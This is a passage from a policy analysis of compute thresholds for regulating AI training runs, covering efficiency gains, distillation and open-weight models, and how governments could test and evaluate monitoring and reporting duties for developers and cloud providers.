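| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Halving time | Compute after two years, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold | 10.4 months | 2 × 10²⁴ |
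| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²³ |
| Scher's forecast | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 2.5 × 10²² |

The last column ranges from 1/5 to 1/400 of the EU threshold, not counting the error bars. Across Ho's interval alone, the two-year figure varies by a factor of about 600.

One problem is that researchers have few models to compare and often have to guess how much compute went into them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of the 6-fold estimate, warns that its cross-check can give absurd results if done carelessly. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Compounding that difference over twelve months would produce a rate of 5¹²-fold a year, or about 240 million-fold. Some labs are also better than others, and a trend line can make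 that difference look like progress over time. Ho accepts that this problem could make the growth rate in one of his own studies as much as nine times too high.

A more fundamental dispute is about who gets the gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after including innovations they had read about but not tested. Much of the rest appears only in larger runs. For example, the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

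If this holds generally, the halving formula overstates how quickly someone with little compute can catch up, and thresholds last longer than the formula suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 2.2-fold figure in the table applies to runs of 10²³ FLOP, a hundred thousand times larger. The study also relied on other research for its estimate of the gains from better data, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress.

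*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers may have found methods that work best in large training runs because they were working on large runs. If an international treaty capped the size of runs, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small ones. An effective cap could therefore make its own threshold outdated sooner.

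A single design change can make training much more efficient. Marin, an open-source project, switched to a design that uses only part of the model for each token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that this made training 6.7 times faster in theory and 3.6 times faster in practice on Google's chips. The theoretical figure is more relevant to a legal threshold, which counts operations, while an inspector counting chips or measuring power would see a change closer to the practical figure. Marin's latest model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time. The plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold.

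Efficiency gains also undercut the reply to Mueller. Spreading a run over 10,000 sites carries a sixfold penalty, but if efficiency improved tenfold each year, that penalty would be cancelled in nine months. If the compute needed instead halved every 8 months, cancelling it would take about 21 months.

### Capability without a large training run

A developer can also improve a model without making its training run much larger, for example by using more compute when the model runs. The main example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that they were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. According to Ho's review, an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times the training compute to match early reasoning models on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science.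 OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses after training. That compute still runs on chips, so cloud companies' usage records could reveal heavy use. But it would be mixed in with ordinary commercial use, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make it about three times cheaper each year to run a model of a given ability.

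Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites an example in which about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. This figure excludes the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier training of the smaller model.

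Distilled models are not as good as the original, particularly the smallest ones. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several-fold in compute across a broad range of tasks, though the saving can be far larger for a narrow skill. The larger saving for narrow skills matters for security because someone who wants help with a particular kind of attack does not need a model that is good at everything.

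The easiest way to get a capable model is to download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, which anyone can copy, modify and run on their own machines. Once a model is public, its developer can't recall it. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies. Someone who downloads a model does no training, so even perfect monitoring of training would not reveal them.

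Open models have tended to follow the frontier fairly closely, and many of the best are Chinese. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four months to fourteen. If a seven-month lag continues and the companies keep publishing their models, a system that monitors training can give a government seven months' warning of a new capability before it becomes widely available. It cannot keep the capability contained after that. (Companies sometimes change their minds about publishing, as Meta has done more than once, so the lag could grow.)

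### Who benefits most from efficiency

Despite these seemingly strong objections, a compute threshold may still catch whoever reaches a new capability first, because the largest developers can use the same efficiency improvements. If everyone's methods become ten times as efficient, a company with ten times as much compute as its rivals keeps its tenfold advantage. It can use the improvement to reach something new, while its rivals catch up to what it could already do.

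Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether companies with less compute can still match those with more. They are unlikely to out-invent the leaders, who pay for the best researchers and can run more experiments. Copying the leaders' methods helps, but the leaders also copy other companies' methods. Only distillation clearly favors the followers, and Epoch AI thinks it narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for all this is thin, and a breakthrough by a smaller company could overturn these conclusions.

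OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that its training used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Within months, DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1's performance with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold, and DeepSeek published the weights. On these figures, the threshold would have covered the first developer but not the one that nearly matched it.

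The difference between the two widens with time. Suppose that a company first reaches some dangerous capability with 10²⁶ FLOP, that the requirement then falls tenfold a year, and that frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year. Two years later, the leading companies are training with 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, far above a threshold of 10²⁵. But the old capability now takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 290 H100s could supply in a hundred days while drawing around 0.4 megawatts. Even after the first year, when the training run would have needed about 4 megawatts, it would have been too small for satellites to find reliably.

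Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. A regulator who wants early notice of what the leading developers can do would still get it, and could use the time to test their models and warn the people most at risk. A government trying to stop anyone from training such a model would also have to stop the developers who come after the first. An official who reports that the system "covers the frontier" may be right and still tell that government very little about whether it can stop them.

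### When a demonstration expires

Evidence that a threshold works should therefore come with an expiry date. If a capability takes *C* FLOP at the time of the test and the threshold is *T*, the requirement falls to the threshold after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/*T*)

For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP and a threshold of 10²⁵, *C*/*T* is 10 and its base-2 logarithm is about 3.3. With a halving time of 8 months, the threshold covers the capability for about 27 months. Ho's best guess for the halving time gives 12 months of coverage, and his 80% interval gives 7 to 40. A cautious government would use the short end of that range, at least until a scheduled reassessment gave it a better estimate of the halving time. If the threshold were also 10²⁶, as in California, the evidence would be out of date almost immediately.

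The formula gives the last date on which training the model from scratch would require a developer to cross the threshold. Distillation or a published model could end coverage much sooner. An inspection system that relies on finding large sites would need a separate date, because it fails once a run becomes too small to detect, regardless of the legal FLOP threshold.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold but, as Ansari notes, sets no formula for doing so. The Commission also faces pressure to raise the threshold, because as ordinary developers use more compute, more of them cross 10²⁵ FLOP with models that are no longer exceptional. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. That would keep the rule focused on frontier models, but models with older capabilities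 would fall below the threshold sooner.

Lowering the compute threshold brings in many more people who have done nothing of concern. Suppose that 200 runs a year exceed a threshold and 2 of them are dangerous. A system that flags 80% of dangerous runs and 1% of harmless ones would produce about 1.6 true alarms and 2 false ones. If a much lower threshold covered 20,000 runs, of which 10 were dangerous, the same system would flag 8 dangerous runs instead of 1.6, but also about 200 harmless ones. There would be 25 false alarms for every true one, and 100 times as many runs to monitor.

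Many of those runs would belong to universities and small businesses. Ansari cites research showing that models well below current thresholds can pose serious safety risks, but that lowering thresholds enough to catch them would disrupt a great deal of legitimate work. Lowering thresholds also weakens the best reason for judging compute monitoring leniently, that it affects only a few large companies. A threshold low enough to catch a run like Pluralis-8B would affect people with a graphics card at home, and the government would need much better evidence to justify monitoring them than to justify monitoring a company with 30,000 H100s.

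## How effectiveness could be shown before and after adoption

The Board could read case files from the telephone records program, but a new monitoring measure has none. Nobody can see a measure's results until it runs, yet critics say that a government should show that the measure is necessary before running it.

### Three ways out of the circle

The strictest approach is to require proof before adoption. In guidelines on proportionality, the EDPS (2019) told EU lawmakers not to propose a measure unless they had proved it necessary. It advised them to set a measurable goal with a deadline, such as a stated percentage fall in a particular crime. It also advised them to check whether the authorities are using their existing powers, and to credit the new measure only with what it adds to those powers.

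The best argument for requiring evidence of effectiveness before adoption is that a government is easiest to persuade to give up a program before it has spent anything on it. Once a program has staff, contractors and a budget, many people have a reason to defend it. The FISA court, for example, renewed the telephone records order about every ninety days for nine years.

The weakness of requiring "proof" before adoption is that it can only be a well-supported prediction. Gathering the support also takes time, which is a problem if the threat is new. But officials can use urgency as an excuse to skip the tests. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (National Research Council, 2008) reports that the US government had skipped proper experiments and wasted hundreds of millions of dollars on security systems that did not work.

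Another answer is provisional adoption, in which the government starts the measure based on a forecast, runs it for a fixed term, and must show results to continue it. Running the measure produces evidence that a forecast cannot, particularly about how people react. The main objection is that temporary measures tend to become permanent, which is why the EDPS wants independent oversight of them. The replacement for the telephone records program had an expiry date, yet the administration asked Congress to make the authority permanent after the NSA had already stopped using it. An expiry date can also end a measure that works, as Section 702's lapse in June 2026 shows. The law therefore also needs to schedule an evaluation early enough for legislators to read it before they vote.

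A government can also require more proof of effectiveness for a measure that intrudes more, as the Board and several courts did. SURVEILLE's *Assessing surveillance technologies*, a briefing from an EU-funded research project that ended in 2015, turns this idea into a scoring system. Each technology gets a usability score from 0 to 10 and an intrusion score from 0 to 16. A higher intrusion score requires a higher usability score, and no usability score can justify an intrusion score of 12 or 16. A separate ethical assessment helps settle close cases. In its scenarios, the project rated checking travelers' suitcases as acceptable, analyzing people's social media connections as questionable, and intercepting all cable traffic crossing the border as impermissible.

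Effectiveness accounts for only three of the ten points in SURVEILLE's usability score. Low cost and privacy-friendly design account for three each, and mature technology for one. A cheap, mature, privacy-friendly system that achieves nothing could therefore score 7. SURVEILLE separately requires that surveillance advance its aim, but the scoring doesn't enforce this requirement.

The intrusion score is the importance of the right (up to 4) times the depth of the intrusion (up to 4) times a factor of up to 1 for how clearly European case law supports those two ratings. A deep intrusion into an important right scores 16 if the case law is clear (4 × 4 × 1), but only 8 if the factor is 0.5. New kinds of surveillance have the least case law, so this factor can lower their scores the most, even though they call for the most caution.

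A more general objection to scaling is that several light measures can each pass easily and still add up to a heavy one. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, recommended that British agencies track the cumulative intrusion from connected automated systems. A chip registry, a power meter and a reporting duty might each reveal little, but together they could give officials a fairly detailed picture of a company's research.

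These answers work better together than separately. A decent forecast and a fixed term should be enough for a light measure that nobody relies on heavily. A more intrusive measure, or one that another government will rely on for its security, should also have to pass a demanding trial before it starts. Requiring strict proof before adoption makes the most sense where repeal could not undo the damage, for example if a government ordered cloud companies to weaken the encryption that protects their customers' data.

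### Evidence before adoption

The National Research Council's committee described how testing normally progresses, from theory to simulations, laboratory tests, small field tests and then larger ones. Most detection methods proposed for compute monitoring are still at the simulation or laboratory stage.

Laboratory results can show that a monitoring technology works, but they are limited evidence that it improves security. *The effectiveness of surveillance technology* (Cayford and Pieters, 2018) distinguishes performance, meaning that a technology functions correctly, from effectiveness, meaning that it contributes to the security goal. A detector that recognizes training on every chip in a laboratory performs well, but it contributes nothing if the people hiding a training run use chips that no detector monitors.

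Courts occasionally insist on scientific evidence of this kind. The EDPS guidelines cite a 2018 case about psychological tests meant to establish whether asylum seekers were telling the truth about their sexual orientation. The CJEU would accept such a test as suitable only if its methods were reliable by international scientific standards. In 2014, it had been far more lenient about stored phone records.

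Voluntary pilots show what happens under ordinary working conditions. Companies that volunteer probably have little to hide, so pilots are good at measuring false alarms but poor at measuring detection. If a pilot flagged three of 300 training runs known to be harmless, the observed false-alarm rate would be 1%, and the true rate would probably lie between about 0.2% and 3%. That would be more evidence than anyone has published for detecting training from power use. A pilot can also show how many hours the reports take to prepare and how long officials take to read them.

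Trials with planted cases are the best way to measure detection in advance. The committee recommended tests in which the operators don't know they are being tested and the testers can do most of what a real opponent might do. Operators who know about a trial will look harder than usual.

If testers plant 30 cases among ordinary work and the system catches all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the same reasoning that applied to the plots the telephone records program missed. The upper bound rises to about 15% if the system misses one case and about 20% if it misses two. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the system would have to catch all 59 of 59 planted cases, and to show that it is below 1%, all 299 of 299.

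Testers can plant substitutes for real training runs, such as an invented cloud customer whose recorded usage crosses a threshold, or a recording of a real run's power draw. Planting 299 real runs would be impractical because each would occupy thousands of chips for months. The recording tests only whether the detector responds. A trial with the invented customer can also test the official response, because it can continue until an official decides what to do. A report left unread for two months would then count as a failure.

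The larger problem with planted cases is that they may not adapt as real opponents do. Thirty variations on one method of concealment are closer to one test than to thirty. Suppose a system catches 90% of the kinds of cases the testers thought of, but only 20% of a kind they didn't. If half of real violators use the kind the testers missed, the system will catch 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of violators. The testers should therefore be an independent team with its own budget and a second attempt after seeing how the first one failed. This narrows the gap between the trial and reality but can't close it, because a state may spend far more on evasion than a test team can.

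The committee thought that no agency or vendor should do all the testing on a system it is promoting, and that testers should report failures as well as successes. For compute monitoring, results from chipmakers, cloud companies or the agency that would run the system would therefore not be enough on their own.

Existing records can show what a measure would have added in the past. The committee wanted developers of new systems to try them on historical data. A cloud company could go through two years of its own billing records, count the customers that a proposed rule would have flagged, and investigate a random sample of them. Officials could then check how many of the large training runs found in the sample were already public. If the rule would have flagged 20 training runs and the developers had announced 18 of them, it could have added at most information about the other two and earlier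 notice of some of the 18. This test requires no new data collection, and it would supply some of the data that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition found missing from the 2024 cloud rule.

Testing a measure on past cases can overstate its effectiveness if its designers had those cases in mind, as the telephone records program's defenders did with al-Mihdhar's calls. The rule being tested should therefore be final before anyone looks at the records.

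### Evidence after adoption

Once a program is running, the officials in charge of it will have their own idea of what counts as success. Cayford and Pieters analyzed statements by American and British intelligence officials from 2006 to 2016 and identified seven measures of effectiveness:

- attacks thwarted
- lives saved
- terrorist or criminal organizations destroyed
- intelligence reports produced
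- how well a tool complements other tools
- support for other agencies
- whether policymakers feel informed

Officials often counted foiled plots even though they said this was the wrong way to judge a program. They also quoted percentages without explaining what would be good enough. David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said that hacking into devices contributed to about 20% of the agency's output. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, judged that the telephone metadata program kept about 85% of its effectiveness after its searches were cut from three hops to two, but did not say how he measured this.

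The US government later described a more formal approach. In its July 2014 report on Section 702, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had asked for a comprehensive method of assessing what counterterrorism programs achieve. Six months later it listed this recommendation as "not implemented", according to The Intercept. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, responded with *Processes for Assessing the Efficacy and Value of Intelligence Programs* (2016). ODNI counts the reports that each intelligence source generates and how often other intelligence products cite them. It also asks experts to divide an imaginary sum, such as "one thousand coins", among the sources according to their value. In a later status report, PCLOB rated the recommendation as "being implemented".

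This is better than a list of success stories, but it measures only use and relative value. The experts have to spend all their coins even if every source is poor, and a source can be cited often for repeating what another source already supplied. ODNI uses the results partly to decide how to allocate resources, which fits Cayford and Pieters' conclusion that concern about cost drives formal evaluations.

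Independent checks are rarer still. In *Plots, murders, and money*, Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen (2018) reviewed documents from American and British oversight bodies over the same decade. They found only one body, the Board, that had examined the effectiveness of particular surveillance programs on its own initiative. The only other evaluation they found, an audit of the NSA data system Trailblazer, began with a complaint to a fraud hotline.

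The 2008 framework seems to have had little effect. The committee wanted agencies to apply it to both existing and new programs. It had studied only unclassified programs, but Nextgov's *Data tools outstrip laws, policies* (2008) reports that the committee considered its findings applicable to classified ones too. The Section 215 program was then in its third year and still secret. The Board was still asking for a method six years later, which suggests that agencies had not taken up the framework. The committee itself said that the government had largely ignored similar advice before. The EDPS guidelines are advisory, and their worked examples come from earlier rulings and opinions. SURVEILLE's method had produced worked scenarios, but a training course and an online tool for police and judges were still only ideas.

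An evaluation of compute monitoring should start with unique findings. When a report arrives, an official could write down what the agency already knew and who else could have supplied the information. These notes would largely answer Elisebeth Collins Cook's complaint about judging a tool years later, if an outsider checked a random sample of them.

The agency should also record every false alarm and what it led to, and how long it takes from the start of a training run to an official decision about it. Cost per useful report is more revealing than cost per report. In the program that replaced the original telephone program, it was about seven times as high as cost per report. For compute monitoring, the cost should include what companies spend on compliance, which doesn't appear in any agency's budget.

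An evaluator needs a second source to estimate what the system missed, which is the hardest thing to measure. Suppose a reporting duty reveals 40 large training runs in a year. Researchers working separately from public sources find 25, of which 20 are also among the 40. The duty therefore revealed 20 of the researchers' 25 runs, or 80%. If that rate holds for all runs, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. Together, the duty and the researchers identified 45 runs, so both missed about five.

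This works only if the sources are independent, and they usually aren't. A developer who hides a run from the regulator will also try to hide it from researchers, so the true detection rate is probably lower than 80%. Even so, an estimate with a known bias is better than an assumed detection rate like the one used to estimate chip smuggling.

The government needs to fix failure criteria for all of these figures in advance, because otherwise defenders of the measure can explain away any result. The criteria also have to allow for years in which nobody breaks the rules. Continuing to plant test cases after adoption solves much of this problem, because a measure meant to guard against a rare event can then fail a test before the event happens.

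### How much to publish

If a trial shows that a system detects 95% of training runs in large data centers and 20% in small ones, publishing the result would help violators evade detection by using small ones. If the government hides the result, nobody outside the government can check whether the system is worth having.

Intelligence agencies have usually chosen to hide such results, which can make public oversight look absurd. PCLOB (2022) recommended that the CIA periodically check whether the use of something "provides continuing value", but the published text omits what that something is. PCLOB's *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022) leaves out what became of the Board's advice on a CIA program using financial data and on an NSA search tool, because both assessments were still classified.

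The National Research Council suggested using scientists with security clearances, advisory committees whose members have clearances, and agencies that test one another's systems. These reviewers can see a system's weaknesses without publishing them, but the public then has to trust people whose evidence it can't see. A government can help by publishing the details that evaders couldn't use. These usually include who designed a trial, how many cases they planted, how often the system raised false alarms and what it all cost. The government can withhold which planted cases got through, since evaders could use that.

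Whether to publish the overall detection rate is harder to decide. A high rate deters violators and a low one encourages them, so a government will be tempted to publish only high rates, and outsiders would soon infer from silence that the rate was low. It would be better for the government to commit in advance to announcing whether the system met its criteria, without giving the margin. Evaders would still learn something from an announced failure, but if the government then ends the measure, there is little left to protect. If it wants to repair the system instead, it could delay the announcement for a fixed period while giving cleared reviewers and legislators the result immediately.

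Secrecy works much less well between governments, since a rival's assurance that a secret test went well will not persuade a state to hold back its own AI development. Each side would probably have to plant its own test cases. The method would have to work even if the people it monitors knew about it, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed such knowledge when they designed their power-based detector.

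### Cloud-provider reporting

There is already good evidence that cloud companies could carry out a duty to report customers who train very large models, since they keep usage records for billing. Ansari describes a proposal under which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For H100s running at 40% of peak speed, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 7 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 3.5 million.

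Ansari also thinks the 2023 executive order showed that cloud reporting is operationally feasible. This overstates what the order showed, because the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs.

There is much less evidence that such reports would be useful. Software that recognizes AI training has done well with cooperative customers, but Ansari notes that it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers. A simple count of chip-hours would also flag companies running finished models for millions of users. The number of such false alarms is unknown, although providers could estimate it from their own records. No one has compared the reports with the less intrusive alternative of requesting information about one suspicious customer.

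The export rule in force since November 2026 may help fill that gap. Its licence applications should show what officials can learn, without a general reporting duty, about large customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries, at least from operators that comply.

Because usage figures reveal little about individuals, this evidence justifies a pilot but not a permanent duty. A two-year pilot could begin with a search of past billing records and include 30 invented customers. It might have to report at least 29 of them and produce at least one important piece of information that a targeted request would not have. If it did neither, the duty should lapse. If it met only the first requirement, officials would know that the reporting worked but not that they needed it.

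### Developer reporting above a threshold

Developer reporting is further along, because the EU's duty has applied since August 2025. Sixteen months is a short record, but it is long enough for a first assessment. The European Commission can now report how many developers have notified it, how many did so within the two weeks allowed, what it learned that they had not already published, and whether it did anything differently as a result. For most compute monitoring, such questions are still hypothetical.

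Even good answers would cover only the developers who reported. Planted cases don't help much with the rest, because a regulator can't easily invent a company that trains frontier models. The nearest substitute is a random audit of developers, including some who say they are below the threshold. An auditor can estimate training compute from the model and from the hardware, then check whether the two estimates agree.

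Suppose a developer reports a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but had 10,000 H100s available for a hundred days. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could have done about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the reported figure. The gap alone doesn't prove the report false, since the developer may have used the rest for experiments or for serving customers, but it gives the auditor a reason to ask for the usage logs. If audits of 30 randomly chosen developers found no false reports, the share of developers misreporting could still be about 10%, as with the planted cases.

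Because compute needs keep falling, each assessment should also include a fresh estimate of what developers can build below the threshold.

A regulator who wants early notice of what the leading companies are doing already has a reasonable case for keeping the reporting duty. It places a small burden on a few large companies, and an audit could check fairly cheaply whether their reports are accurate. These reasons don't justify the duty for a government looking for hidden training.
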